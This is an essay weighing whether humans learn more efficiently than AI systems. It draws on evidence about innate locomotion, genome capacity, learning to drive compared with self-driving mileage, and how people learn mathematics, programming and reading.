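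*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) tested models trained on SAYCam and concluded that video alone may not be enough to learn intuitive physics. It used pairs of clips, one physically possible and one impossible, and counted how often the impossible clip surprised a model more. Aw's network did well on a different test, which leaves out object permanence, the knowledge that things still exist when they are out of sight. Bowers raised a more general objection in 2025. As summarised in *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026), he argued that the training of these models differs so much from a child's learning that they can't support conclusions about children. That seems too strong for the question here, because a model that learns from a child's data shows that the data were sufficient, however unlike a child the model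 is.

### Foals, infants and robots

Sutskever's concession is better supported for locomotion. Undisturbed foals in *Neonatal Handling Affects Durably Bonding and Social Development* first stood 16 to 111 minutes after birth. Foals can move with reasonable coordination within a few hours, which leaves little time for learning. According to *Early Development of Locomotion in the Term Piglet Model*, newborn piglets lengthen their stride and speed up over the first days, but the relative timing of their leg movements does not change from birth.

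The spinal cord can produce some of this pattern without the brain. *Gait Transitions in Human Infants* reviews experiments in which kittens could walk, trot and gallop even though researchers had cut their spinal cords in the first weeks of life. People seem to have inherited something similar. Newborns make irregular stepping movements that typically disappear after a few weeks, but *Emergence of Different Gaits in Infancy* reports that adults still use the underlying muscle patterns, in new combinations, when they walk.

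A good part of the year a baby takes to walk is probably the brain maturing on a schedule, so it would be a mistake to count all of it as slow learning. In *A unifying model for timing of walking onset*, Garwicz, Christensson and Psouni (2009) compared 24 species and found that differences in when animals start walking make much more sense if age is counted from conception instead of birth. Adult brain size predicts the age at the first unsupported step very well. Sheep and elk must run soon after birth, and *Comparing Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Across Species* notes that evolution achieved this by lengthening pregnancy rather than speeding up brain development. Genes also influence the schedule within our own species. *Genome-wide association meta-analysis of age at onset of walking*, which covers more than 70,000 infants, links the age of first walking to genes that are active in the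 brain about halfway through pregnancy.

From there, infants improve through an enormous amount of practice. In *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, Adolph, Cole and colleagues (2012) filmed infants of 12 to 19 months at free play and counted an average of 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. The often-repeated daily totals of 14,208 steps and 102 falls assume six hours of this activity, which would add up to over 400,000 steps a month. The infants took more steps, went further and fell less as they gained experience. No two steps are quite alike, and this variety may be useful. In *Variety Wins*, a 2018 study of simulated soccer-playing robots, varied walking practice prepared the robots better for play than less varied practice did.

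Walking is therefore weak evidence that humans have a better learning algorithm, because its basic rhythm seems to be inherited and toddlers refine it over hundreds of thousands of attempts.

Robots can now learn to walk in less than half an hour. In 2022 Laura Smith, Ilya Kostrikov and Sergey Levine had a four-legged robot walking after about 20 minutes of practice in the real world, with no simulation beforehand. In late 2025 Younggyo Seo and colleagues trained a walking controller for humanoid robots in 15 minutes of simulation on a single graphics card. The simulated robot gets far more than 15 minutes of practice, because thousands of copies of it practise at once. Even a thousand copies running at real-time speed would collect 250 hours of practice in that time, which is about six weeks for a toddler who is on the move for six hours a day. Engineers also give the robots a good deal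 to start with, such as a body built for walking, motors that can hold a posture, and a score that rewards moving forward without falling. Given this modest prior, an ordinary algorithm learns to walk with less practice than a child gets.

People still learn new physical skills faster than robots do. Sutskever told Patel that robots can become dexterous after a huge amount of simulated training, but that teaching one a new skill in the real world as quickly as a person learns it "seems very out of reach". Patel writes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended work by themselves. This supports Sutskever's view better than walking does, because our ancestors never operated robot arms. But the operator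 has used their own arms for decades, and much of that control should carry over.

### What fits in a genome

Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes for the human genome allows a byte for each base pair. Each base pair is one of only four possibilities and so carries at most two bits:

3 billion base pairs × 2 bits = 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes

The 1 to 2% of the genome that codes for proteins holds between 7.5 and 15 megabytes. The human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Storing a single bit for each, enough to mark it "strong" or "weak", would take about 17,000 times the capacity of the whole genome. A full wiring diagram would also have to record which cell each synapse leads to. With some 86 billion nerve cells in the brain, that takes 37 bits per synapse and raises the total to about 600,000 times the genome's capacity. Correcting Patel's factor-of-four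 error strengthens his argument and leaves his conclusion unchanged.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. Genes can't list the connections of a brain, so they must contain rules for growing one. They can still hold a lot of skill. A horse's genome is slightly smaller than a human's, and its brain also has far more connections than its genes could list, yet a foal can stand within two hours of birth.

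A rule can be much shorter than what it produces. A convolutional network applies one small grid of numbers, for example three by three, at every position in an image. In an image 256 pixels square, those nine numbers determine nearly 600,000 connections. Using the same grid everywhere also builds in an assumption that is useful for almost any picture. In 2024, Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested the general idea by encoding the connections of trained artificial networks in a much smaller "genome". They compressed several standard networks by several orders of magnitude, and before any training, the networks rebuilt from these genomes could perform nearly as well as the fully trained originals.

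A genome can't hold a pretrained model, but it has room for gaits, assumptions about space and objects, and routines like the ones Aw and colleagues wrote by hand, which they describe as compact enough to pass through the genomic bottleneck.

Patel thinks evolution found good settings for learning and good loss functions, and he credits the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone with the view that the loss functions were more important. Marblestone also includes reward functions, which score outcomes. Hunger, pain, curiosity and the wish for other people's approval would all be inherited reward functions. Such functions can be short to write down and still determine what a brain learns from experience.

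The vision studies fit Marblestone's view quite well. A very short objective, "treat what you see from one moment to the next as the same thing", was enough to turn views of a single object into shape perception. Imprinting works similarly. The rule "stay near the first thing that moves" doesn't describe a hen, but it keeps a chick close to one, which gives the chick a stream of useful views.

The evidence that reward functions make learning *fast* is weaker. The LessWrong writer Byrnes was replying to thinks the best support comes from Atari games in which points are rare, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*. Programs rewarded only for points make almost no progress in these games. Agent57, a DeepMind program with an added reward for novelty, beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual set. But it needed tens of billions of frames of play, so curiosity made those games learnable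 without making the program sample-efficient. Byrnes attributes most of the human advantage to a method of learning and planning that nobody has yet discovered, and only a little to the rewards.

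## How quickly do people learn to drive, and what do they already know?

Driving looks like a better test of how well people learn than walking does, because cars have existed for less than 150 years. AI researchers often cite how quickly teenagers pick it up. Sutskever told Patel, "After 10 hours, you're good to go." He credited the observation to LeCun, a neural network pioneer who spent years as Meta's chief AI scientist, but LeCun usually says about 20 hours. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives that figure for "a teenager who has never sat behind a steering wheel". LeCun (2024) repeated it on a slide for a talk at Harvard, and Gairola (2026), in *Yann LeCun Says LLMs Are 'Incredibly' Useful*, reports him using it again at a summit in India. In an earlier interview, O'Reilly's *Yann LeCun*, he said 15 hours "without crashing into anything".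 These are round numbers from talks and interviews, and real learners take longer.

### From first lesson to safe driver

Surveys of newly qualified drivers in Britain found an average of 37 to 52 hours with an instructor and another 13 to 20 with family or friends, according to the Department for Transport's *Introducing a minimum learning period for learner drivers (category B driving licence)* (2026). The total, 50 to 72 hours, is at least five times Sutskever's figure and about three times LeCun's. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs the British driving test, used to publish a similar average of 45 hours of lessons and 22 of private practice (Collingwood, *How Many Hours of Practice Do You Really Need*). It removed the figure from its website when the government began consulting on a compulsory minimum, according to DVSA's *Consultation launched on introducing a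 Minimum Learning Period*.

Some learners practise for longer than they need to, so these averages probably overstate the practice needed to pass the test. Governments set legal minimums at what they think is prudent, typically 40 to 50 supervised hours in North America and up to 120 in parts of Australasia. When New South Wales raised its minimum from 50 hours to 120, the pass rate rose by only 5 percentage points, although the state made the test harder at the same time. Queensland went from no minimum to 100 hours, and the rise in its pass rate was not statistically significant. Most people seem to learn what the test measures in the first several dozen hours. Twenty hours is plausibly enough to learn to handle a car in ordinary traffic with an adult alongside.

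The supervising adult matters a great deal. Researchers led by the US National Institutes of Health put recording devices in the cars of 90 teenagers with learner's permits and 131 experienced adults in Virginia, and tracked the teenagers for a year before and a year after they got their licences (Education Week, 2018). According to NICHD's *Teen crash risk highest during first three months after getting driver's license*, the teenagers were eight times as likely to have a crash or near miss in their first three months with a licence as in their last three on a permit. While on permits, they had about as many as the experienced adults. They can't have become much worse at driving overnight, but they had lost a supervisor who spotted hazards and discouraged showing off, and some had probably begun driving at night or with friends in the car. LeCun's 15 hours without a crash are therefore partly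 due to the supervisor.

After licensing, crash rates fall quickly for about six months and then more slowly, which *Learning to Drive Safely* calls a classic learning curve. Practice is not the only cause. *Why do drivers become safer over the first three months of driving?* (Day, Thompson and colleagues, 2018) found that new drivers' thrill-seeking and feelings about their status as drivers changed along with their skill. Growing up may help as well. A 2013 analysis by Ehsani, Bingham and Shope (summarised by the Department for Transport) looked at US states that had tightened their rules. Fatal collision rates among 16- and 17-year-olds fell by 7% where states made learners wait a minimum number of months, but requiring a minimum number of supervised hours had no significant effect.

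Drivers appear to take years to become as safe as experienced adults. In Britain in 2024, crashes killed or seriously injured 127 drivers aged 17 to 24 for every billion miles that their age group drove. The rate was 60 for drivers in their late twenties, 39 for those aged 30 to 35, and 24, the lowest, for those aged 56 to 60. These rates are not a pure learning curve, because they include injured drivers whoever caused the crash and reflect age and when and where people drive as well as experience. Someone who drives 7,000 miles a year at an average of 30 miles an hour will spend over 2,300 hours at the wheel in a decade.

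### What a learner already knows

DVSA's *Driving skills* (2026) divides learning to drive into 27 skills in eight groups. Some groups cover handling the car, and others cover watching the road, getting through junctions, coping with different roads and weather, and driving without help. Pedals and gears are new to most seventeen-year-olds. Much of the rest extends skills they have used since they were toddlers, such as keeping to a path, judging a gap, or noticing that somebody is about to step out in front of them. Tim Clayton, who has taught more than 500 people to drive, commented under the announcement that almost all of them could work out about three-quarters of what was happening without being told. His pupils are mostly over 25, so they have had longer than a teenager to watch traffic.

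Judging when to brake shows how an old ability can carry over. In 1976 the psychologist David Lee pointed out that a driver can tell how soon a collision will happen without knowing either the distance to the obstacle or the speed of approach. Suppose the obstacle is W wide and Z away, and the gap is closing at speed v. Its image in the eye spans an angle θ of about W/Z, and that angle grows at a rate of about W × v/Z². Dividing one by the other removes the width:

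time to contact = θ ÷ (rate of growth of θ) = Z/v

If the image of a stopped lorry is growing by a quarter of its size each second, the lorry is about four seconds away. A child could use the same ratio to judge when a ball will arrive. Researchers disagree about how much people rely on this ratio, but anyone who has run around a playground has practised some version of this judgement for years, though at lower speeds.

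Teenagers have also watched a lot of driving. A child who spends half an hour a day in cars from the age of five has ridden for about 2,200 hours by seventeen, at least thirty times as long as the average learner practises. Passengers don't steer, and it is unclear how much children learn by watching, but learners already know what a red light means when they start their first lesson.

LeCun explains the 20 hours by saying that teenagers already have a world model, an internal model of how their surroundings respond to actions, which people build mainly by watching and trying things out. In Meta AI's example, a teenager who has never driven on snow still knows that it is slippery and that driving too fast could cause a skid. LeCun thinks machines lack a good way to acquire such knowledge, so he too believes that people learn better in some respect. But he thinks most of this better learning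 happens in the seventeen years before the first lesson, while Sutskever's remark about ten hours draws attention to the lessons.

Over the past century, engineers have also made driving easier to learn, as people do with other skills they design for one another. Ford's Model T, introduced in 1908, had one pedal for changing gear, another for reversing and a third for braking, and the driver worked the throttle with a lever by the steering wheel. Today the accelerator and brake are in the same place in practically every car. Highway engineers have added lane markings and put signs where people look, in letters large enough to read at the speed limit. Self-driving cars benefit from well-marked roads too, but designers chose the signs, signals and sight lines to suit human eyes.

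### Rats and goldfish

Other animals can learn to steer vehicles if the controls suit them. Elizabeth Crawford, Kelly Lambert and colleagues (2020), in *Enriched environment exposure accelerates rodent driving skills*, taught rats to drive a small car made from a plastic food container. A rat stood on the metal floor and gripped a copper bar, which closed an electrical circuit and moved the car. It steered by choosing which bar to grip. Over several months of training for rewards of sweet cereal, the rats learned to drive forwards and then to steer in more complicated patterns. Rats that had lived in a stimulating enclosure with objects to explore learned better than rats from standard laboratory cages. Both groups had the same training, so the difference came from their earlier experience.

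Shachar Givon, Ronen Segev and colleagues (2022), in *From fish out of water to new insights on navigation mechanisms in animals*, put a goldfish tank on wheels. A camera tracked the fish, and when the fish swam up to a wall of the tank and faced outwards, the vehicle moved in that direction. After a few days of training, the fish could drive across a room to a coloured target to earn food. They reached the target from different starting points, corrected their course after hitting a wall, and ignored decoys.

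Goldfish quickly learned to drive a wheeled tank, which is at least as new to them as algebra is to people. Givon and colleagues concluded that the fish had transferred an existing ability to represent space and navigate. By Sutskever's reasoning, though, such quick success at an evolutionarily novel skill ought to count as evidence of an excellent general learning algorithm. The vehicle's design helped, since the controls required little more than swimming towards the target, as fish already do when they want to reach something. A short computer program that looked for the target's colour and turned towards it would need no practice.

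The comparison with people is limited, because the rats and fish did not have to deal with traffic, signs or other drivers. But the experiments do show that steering a new kind of vehicle does not necessarily require a new skill.

### How much driving do the machines need?

Self-driving cars have driven far more miles than any person could. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had driven about 200 million autonomous miles on public roads by June 2026, according to the LessWrong post that Byrnes was answering. Tesla's customers had driven about 10 billion miles with its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software, which steers, accelerates and brakes while a person watches and must be ready to take over. Waymo also trains its software on billions of simulated miles.

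*The data black hole at the center of AI* compares this with the teenager's 20 hours. Even counting sixteen years of everyday life as training, Patel writes, a teenager has had at least 1,000 to 10,000 times less data than Waymo and Tesla needed. Sixteen years at sixteen waking hours a day is about 93,000 hours. At an average of 30 miles an hour, Tesla's 10 billion miles took about 333 million hours, which is about 3,600 times as long and within Patel's range. Waymo's 200 million miles took 6.7 million hours, only about 70 times as long. Simulation closes much of the gap between Waymo's figure and Patel's range, since every billion simulated miles adds about 360 times the teenager's waking hours. A car also records several camera views at once, so hours may understate its data.

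But these totals include miles that weren't needed for learning. Most of Waymo's miles are taxi rides. When Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, it had driven roughly 20 million miles on public roads, which would take about seven times as many hours as a teenager has been awake. But it had also simulated more than 10 billion miles. Tesla's total is also an upper limit on the miles needed, because the company needn't train on every uneventful mile its customers drive.

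Companies also need miles to establish that a car is safe, which is a different matter from teaching it to drive. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how many. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. If a fleet were exactly as dangerous as that, its chance of covering n miles without a death would be:

e^(−1.09 × n / 100 million)

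If a company's cars were only as safe as human drivers, the chance of their covering 275 million miles without a death would be 5%. The company would therefore have to drive that far without a death to be 95% confident that its cars had a lower death rate than human drivers. Learner drivers don't have to meet this standard. A British examiner watches a learner drive for about 40 minutes and relies on long experience of how people who pass go on to drive.

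Waymo's cars have also reached a higher standard than a new driver. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025) compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with estimates for human drivers in the same areas and found 85% fewer crashes involving serious injuries. The company was assessing its own product, which operates only in places it has chosen and mapped, but the difference is large. Tesla's supervised miles can't support a similar comparison, because a driver is there to prevent crashes. To compare learning speed fairly, we would need to know when the software first drove as well as a seventeen-year-old with a new licence, and we can't tell that from either company's mileage.

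LeCun holds machines to a tougher standard than new drivers. He complains on his slide that "unlimited Level-5 autonomous driving" does not exist, and The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports him making the same point in 2026. A Level 5 car can drive itself anywhere, and in any conditions, that a person could manage. No company sells one, but a teenager with 20 hours of practice would not meet that standard either, since they are not ready for an icy motorway at night.

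Waymo's cars had driven 20 million real miles by 2020, which amounts to about 670,000 hours. A British learner needs 50 to 72 hours of practice to get a licence, so the cars had roughly 10,000 times as much practice, even before counting simulated miles. Some mixture of what the learner already knows and how the learner learns has to account for the gap.

### Pretrained people and small computers

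The LessWrong post offers two explanations for how quickly people learn to drive. The first is that the thirty hours of learning are fine-tuning, which follows nearly two decades of pretraining. Fine-tuning means further training of an already capable model on a narrower task.

The second is the size of the computer in the car. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory. At four bits per parameter, that holds at most 32 billion parameters, and the rest of the driving software needs space too. The author puts the human brain at about 150 trillion synapses, some 4,700 times as many. Small networks generally need more data than large ones to reach the same error, so on this account Tesla needs more miles of driving data to compensate for its smaller network, and the onboard computer limits how reliable the car can become. The author adds that Waymo and Tesla already train their software in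 learned simulations of the road, so the lack of a world model can't be what holds them back.

The onboard computer may well limit how good a finished car can get, but it is a poor explanation of how much data the car needs. Training happens in data centres, where engineers can train a large network and use it to teach a small one. According to the post, a trained model can be much smaller than the system that produced it. If size were the main obstacle, a huge network in a data centre should be able to learn from a few dozen hours of driving. The comparison with the whole brain also overstates how much of it driving needs, since a driver's synapses also store a language and a few thousand faces. And Waymo's cars, whose software has to run on onboard computers, already have fewer serious crashes than human drivers in the areas they serve.

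The pretraining explanation is much stronger, and Byrnes accepts it. He agrees that comparing a teenager's thirty hours of practice with Waymo's training data is "apples-and-oranges". His challenge gives the machine eighteen years of general experience before its thirty hours in a real car, so that it has the same head start as the teenager. He also rejects in advance the replies that a system able to meet the challenge exists in principle but would be too big for a car, and that the only obstacle is the amount of computing required.

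The author replied with a different proposal that starts from EfficientZero V2, a program that learns a model of a game and plans its moves inside that model. The author gave about a 60% chance that a scaled-up version, needing more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's computer, would learn to drive as well as a person given about two years of varied real driving. The author conceded that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing, especially for world models whose knowledge transfers to new situations, and denied that this route would be easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

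This doesn't meet the challenge, because two years of driving around the clock is about 17,500 hours, nearly 600 times what Byrnes allowed. But it is only a sixth of the roughly 105,000 hours that a person has been awake by eighteen. If that estimate is right, the system would need less total experience than a person but far more driving. Whether the person or the system looks like the better learner therefore depends on whether childhood counts as practice.

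Byrnes's main evidence is that nobody has built a self-driving car his way. That is fair evidence about the algorithms people know how to use, but it is less persuasive about what those algorithms could do, because a company with a working fleet and a good simulator has little reason to start again with a general-purpose program wandering around virtual worlds. If he is right, though, the missing ability is probably the one LeCun describes, turning years of ordinary life into knowledge that is useful in a car. People's advantage would then show up during the thirty hours of lessons but might come from earlier learning.

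In 2024, Waymo's researchers tried something a little like the experiment when they fine-tuned Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, to plan a car's path from camera images. They tested the resulting model, EMMA, on nuScenes, a public collection of about five and a half hours of recorded driving, and it matched the human drivers' paths more closely than earlier systems had. A broadly trained model had learned part of driving from very little driving data. But predicting a path in a recording is easier than driving, where every small mistake changes what the cameras record next. The researchers also reported that EMMA could process only a few images at a time, did not use laser or radar sensors, and needed a lot of computing.

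## What do people draw on when they learn mathematics and programming?

People learn to drive quickly in large part because they already know about roads, people and moving objects. Sutskever's case therefore depends on mathematics and programming, and on people having what he described to Patel as "great ability, reliability, robustness, and ability to learn" in such recent domains. It is not obvious that most people have great ability in either.

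### School mathematics and first programming courses

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, tests 15-year-olds around the world every few years in a survey called PISA. In the 2025 round, 65% of pupils in OECD countries reached the baseline in mathematics, according to the OECD's 2026 note on the results for Costa Rica. Pupils at the baseline can work out how to represent a simple situation mathematically, for example to compare the lengths of two routes or convert a price into another currency. Only 8% reached the top levels, where pupils can model complicated situations and choose between strategies.

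A pupil who has four hours of mathematics a week, 38 weeks a year, for nine years gets nearly 1,400 hours of lessons. After roughly that much teaching, about a third of pupils in these countries fall short of the baseline.

Results also vary widely by place. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* gives an average mathematics score of 463 for its member countries, the lowest on record, and 612 for the four Chinese provinces and cities that took part together. Pupils of this age typically gain about 20 points per year of schooling, so the gap would equal more than seven years. The OECD warns against applying that conversion mechanically to whole countries, but even a much smaller gap would be hard to explain by the learning algorithm, which pupils in Shanghai and Paris presumably share.

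So "great ability" and "reliability" describe a minority of the people who study mathematics. Even so, pupils learn something from far less data than a frontier model receives. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, 1,400 hours of lessons come to less than 3 million words. The model's training text is millions of times longer, though most of it isn't mathematics.

*Pass Rates in Introductory Programming and in other STEM Disciplines* (Simon, Luxton-Reilly and colleagues, 2019) found that about 75% of students pass their first university programming course, which is towards the low end for introductory courses in science, technology and mathematics. Three earlier surveys found pass rates of 67%, 68% and 73%. Pass rates measure difficulty only roughly, because each university sets its own standard and students also leave for unrelated reasons. But they suggest that a first programming course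 is about as hard as a first physics course, and people don't usually cite physics as something the brain learns easily.

Prat, Madhyastha and colleagues (2020) provide a better measure of speed in *Relating Natural Language Aptitude to Individual Differences in Learning Programming Languages*. Adults aged 18 to 35 who had never programmed took ten 45-minute sessions of an online Python course, seven and a half hours in all. They then had 30 minutes to write a program that plays Rock-Paper-Scissors against its user. They could run and test their code but not look anything up, and the instructions broke part of the problem into steps.

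The 36 people in the final analysis scored 57% on average, with a range from 1% to 92%. The fastest moved through the lessons two and a half times as quickly as the slowest. At 2,000 words an hour, the whole course amounts to about 15,000 words. Getting more than halfway to a small working game from that much text would be fast for a learner that starts from scratch, but these people could already read the instructions and presumably knew how to play Rock-Paper-Scissors.

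Prat and colleagues tested the learners beforehand to see which abilities would predict success. On average across three measures of learning, tests of reasoning and working memory (the capacity to hold information in mind and update it) explained 34% of the variation between learners. Aptitude for foreign languages explained 17%, and numeracy only 2%.

The last figure probably understates how useful numeracy is. On its own, numeracy correlated with learning speed nearly as strongly as language aptitude did (0.52 against 0.56). The study used stepwise regression, which adds predictors one at a time and credits any overlap in what they explain to whichever is added first. With 36 people, a slightly different sample might have changed the order. The study does show that much of the difference between fast and slow learners of Python was measurable before any of them had seen Python code.

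### How many attempts does a skill take?

Teaching software provides much larger records. Ken Koedinger, Paulo Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, analysed 27 sets of data from tutoring programs, online courses and educational games, with 1.3 million attempts by nearly 7,000 learners. Each data set divides its subject into small skills and records whether a student's first try at each exercise was right. The model they fitted is a straight line:

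log odds of a right answer = starting level + learning rate × earlier attempts at that skill

The log odds are the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. They are 0 when a student gets half the answers right and about 1.4 when the student gets 80% right. Both the starting level and the learning rate can differ between students and between skills.

*Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026) restates the main results. The typical student got about 65% right at the first attempt and needed about 7 attempts to reach 80%. Starting levels differed so much that a student at the 25th percentile needed about 13 attempts to reach 80%, while a student at the 75th percentile needed 4. When students were ranked by learning rate instead, the corresponding numbers were about 8 and 7.

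In the Bayesian account, the starting level stands in for the prior, and the learning rate for how much a learner extracts from each example. On that reading, people differ much more in what they bring to a lesson than in what they learn from each exercise, as we would expect if everyone ran roughly the same learning algorithm. We could not conclude from this whether the algorithm is better than a machine's, because no machine did the exercises.

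Seven attempts also sounds quicker than it is, because the typical student was already right about two times in three and got instruction after each mistake. A school subject contains many such skills. In one data set, primary-school pupils worked on 60 skills involving fractions, and the median pupil made 906 attempts. Carvalho says in Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner* that all the systems in the study create favourable conditions, in which students actively answer questions and get immediate feedback.

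Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali later fitted the model to 821,890 observations of over 15,000 students on six topics in school mathematics, in *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, and also found that learning rates varied little. All three work for Carnegie Learning, the company that makes the tutoring program, and they caution that the model is new and gave some puzzlingly imprecise estimates. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* covers more than 612,000 interactions with online chemistry lessons at American two-year colleges. Students with weaker mathematics started lower on the mathematical topics but improved at nearly the same rate.

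Lee and colleagues doubt that learning rates really vary so little between learners. Good tutoring software drills students on a skill only until they master it, so some practice sequences are far longer than others. In one online university course, 16% of the sequences had more than ten attempts and made up 80% of the data. Learning curves flatten with practice, so a straight line fitted to a long sequence is shallower than one fitted to its first few attempts.

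When Lee and colleagues kept only the first ten attempts at each skill, the estimated spread in starting levels barely changed, but the estimated spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118%. Where they had enough data, they also fitted short and long sequences separately. In a set of high-school geometry exercises, the fit to short sequences implies that a student one standard deviation above the average learning rate learns three times as fast as a student one standard deviation below it, compared with 1.4 times as fast in the fit to long sequences.

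A student who masters a skill in three attempts and one who needs thirty end up in different groups, so neither number can be taken as the true one. Koedinger's regularity may partly result from which attempts the model includes. The finding that students start from very different levels holds in every version of the analysis, and it is the one that points to prior knowledge.

### Abilities that need no lessons

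The psychologist David Geary has argued since the 1990s that schools exist because evolution did not prepare children for what schools teach. He calls abilities "biologically primary" if children everywhere develop them by playing, talking and exploring. These include speech, recognising faces, finding one's way and a feel for small quantities. He calls reading, written arithmetic and algebra "biologically secondary" because they appear only in some cultures, and most children learn them through deliberate teaching and a lot of effort. *Computer programmers show distinct, expertise-dependent brain responses* similarly likens learning to code to learning to read and write, rather than to learning speech, which children pick up largely without noticing.

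Geary agrees with Sutskever that algebra is too recent for evolution to have adapted anyone to it, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that people should find it slow and hard to learn. He argues that they can learn it at all partly because secondary abilities are built from primary ones. He also argues that reasoning and working memory evolved to deal with conditions that changed within a lifetime, and so can cope with things no ancestor met.

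That second part is quite close to Sutskever's view, since it also credits people with an inherited and very general capacity. But this capacity to hold a problem in mind and reason about it helps a student get more out of a worked example, which doesn't obviously mean that the brain has a better rule for changing its connections.

The boundary between primary and secondary knowledge is not sharp. In 1985 Terezinha Carraher, David Carraher and Analúcia Schliemann studied five street vendors, aged 9 to 15, in the Brazilian city of Recife. The researchers posed as customers and asked what various purchases would cost, and the children got 98% of the sums right. When the same children were later given the same sums as written exercises, they got 37% right. The vendors often used methods of their own, such as repeatedly adding the price of three coconuts. So children can learn a fair amount of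 arithmetic with little help from school, if it involves money and goods.

The vendors' results also bear on robustness, because their skill worked almost perfectly in one setting but mostly failed when they had to solve the same problem on paper. Sutskever finds this kind of failure very strange in AI models.

### Number before number words

The best candidate for an evolutionarily old ability that people draw on in mathematics is a sense of approximate number. In 1998 Elizabeth Brannon and Herbert Terrace taught rhesus monkeys to touch pictures in order of how many things they showed, from one to four. Without further training, the monkeys could also order pictures showing five to nine things. In 2000 Fei Xu and Elizabeth Spelke found that six-month-old infants notice when 8 dots change to 16, but not when 8 change to 12.

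Performance in these experiments depends on the ratio between the numbers, so 8 and 16 are much easier to tell apart than 108 and 116. The same is true of adults who have no time to count. Jessica Cantlon and Brannon showed monkeys and university students two sets of dots, one after the other, and asked them to choose the picture with the right total. The students were right 94% of the time and the monkeys 76%, and both did worse as the ratio between the two choices got closer to 1.

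People with few number words also have an approximate sense of number. The Mundurukú of the Brazilian Amazon have words for numbers up to about five and use even some of those loosely. In 2004 Pierre Pica, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues reported that Mundurukú speakers could estimate, compare and add sets of up to 80 dots about as well as French speakers. But the Mundurukú speakers became unreliable at exact subtraction of dots once the starting number passed three or four.

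People seem to have to learn exact numbers. Children who can recite the numbers up to ten will often hand over a random handful when an adult asks for three toys. They typically learn what "one" means, then "two", then "three", over many months before they grasp that the last word in a count gives the size of the whole set. This learning is slow even though the rule is very simple and parents are keen to teach it.

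The number sense probably gives children something to attach number words to, but it seems to contribute only modestly to later mathematics. In 2017 Michael Schneider and colleagues pooled dozens of studies and found a correlation of about 0.24 between people's skill at comparing sets of dots and their mathematical competence, which amounts to around 6% of the variation. Brannon's laboratory reported in 2013 that practice at estimating sums of dots made adults better at ordinary arithmetic, but it failed to replicate the result in 2021. If an inherited prior explains much of how people learn algebra, it has to be broader than a sense of quantity.

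### How reading reuses the visual system

In 2007, Dehaene and Laurent Cohen proposed a general account called neuronal recycling. Brain regions for reading or arithmetic have not had time to evolve, so each new cultural skill takes over circuits that evolved for something similar enough. If that is right, the same skill should use much the same part of the brain in people of every culture, and should inherit some of the older function's quirks.

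Reading is the case scientists have studied most. Skilled readers of English, Hebrew and Chinese all use a small patch on the underside of the brain's left hemisphere, within a region that recognises objects and faces. Reading also shows the sort of quirk the theory predicts. The visual system tends to treat mirror images as alike, because an object is the same object when it faces the other way, and so children learning to read confuse *b* with *d*.

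The location of the brain patch that recognises words is not arbitrary. In 2016 Zeynep Saygin and colleagues scanned children's brains at five, before they could read, and again at eight. The pattern of connections in each child's brain at five predicted where the patch would be at eight.

In 2010 Dehaene and colleagues compared 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal who had learned to read in childhood, as adults, or not at all. A patch of visual cortex responded more strongly to written words the better a person could read, even among those who had learned as adults. It also responded somewhat less to faces in people who could read, which suggested that reading may displace some of the response to faces. A later study of literate and illiterate adults in India found the stronger response to words but not the weaker response to faces, so that displacement is in doubt.

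Baboons can learn to tell written English words from non-words, which is part of reading. In 2012 Jonathan Grainger, Joël Fagot and colleagues gave six baboons free access to touch screens that showed strings of four letters, and rewarded them with food for sorting English words from strings such as DRAN or TELK. Over about six weeks the baboons learned to recognise between 81 and 308 words each, and could tell them from more than 7,000 non-words with nearly 75% accuracy. They were also more likely to accept a word they had never seen than a new non-word, so they had learned something about which letters go together in English. In 2020 Rishi Rajalingham, James DiCarlo and colleagues recorded from the visual cortex of macaques that had no such training. A simple classifier could use this activity to do the baboons' task about as well as the baboons had.

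The baboon experiment is strong evidence that reading rests on an old ability to recognise objects from combinations of their parts, but poor evidence that old abilities make learning fast. The baboons needed tens of thousands of trials to learn a few hundred words, while a schoolchild with mostly the same visual system comes to recognise many thousands. Unlike the baboons, the child has a spoken language to connect the letters to and a teacher who explains the connection. These advantages may account for the whole difference, or the child may also be a better learner. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

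### Brain scans of mathematicians and programmers

In 2016 Marie Amalric and Dehaene scanned 15 professional mathematicians and 15 academics of similar standing from other fields, using a method that detects brain activity through changes in blood flow. Everyone listened to statements and had four seconds to judge each one true, false or meaningless. Some statements covered university-level algebra, analysis, geometry and topology, and the rest covered other subjects, such as history.

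When the mathematicians thought about the mathematical statements, parts of the parietal, frontal and lower temporal lobes became more active on both sides of the brain. The other statements activated areas that process language and general knowledge. The mathematical regions were largely the same ones that responded to written numbers and simple sums in both groups of academics. Amalric and Dehaene concluded that advanced mathematics grows out of ancient circuits for number and space. Two years later, with Isabelle Denghien, they found much the same pattern in three blind mathematicians, so the pattern can't depend on having seen the formulas.

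But many of these regions belong to the multiple-demand network, a set of areas in the frontal and parietal lobes that become active during almost any difficult task. People have to work out whether a mathematical statement is true, whereas they can often judge a historical one from memory. The contrast may therefore reflect reasoning in general as well as anything specific to number.

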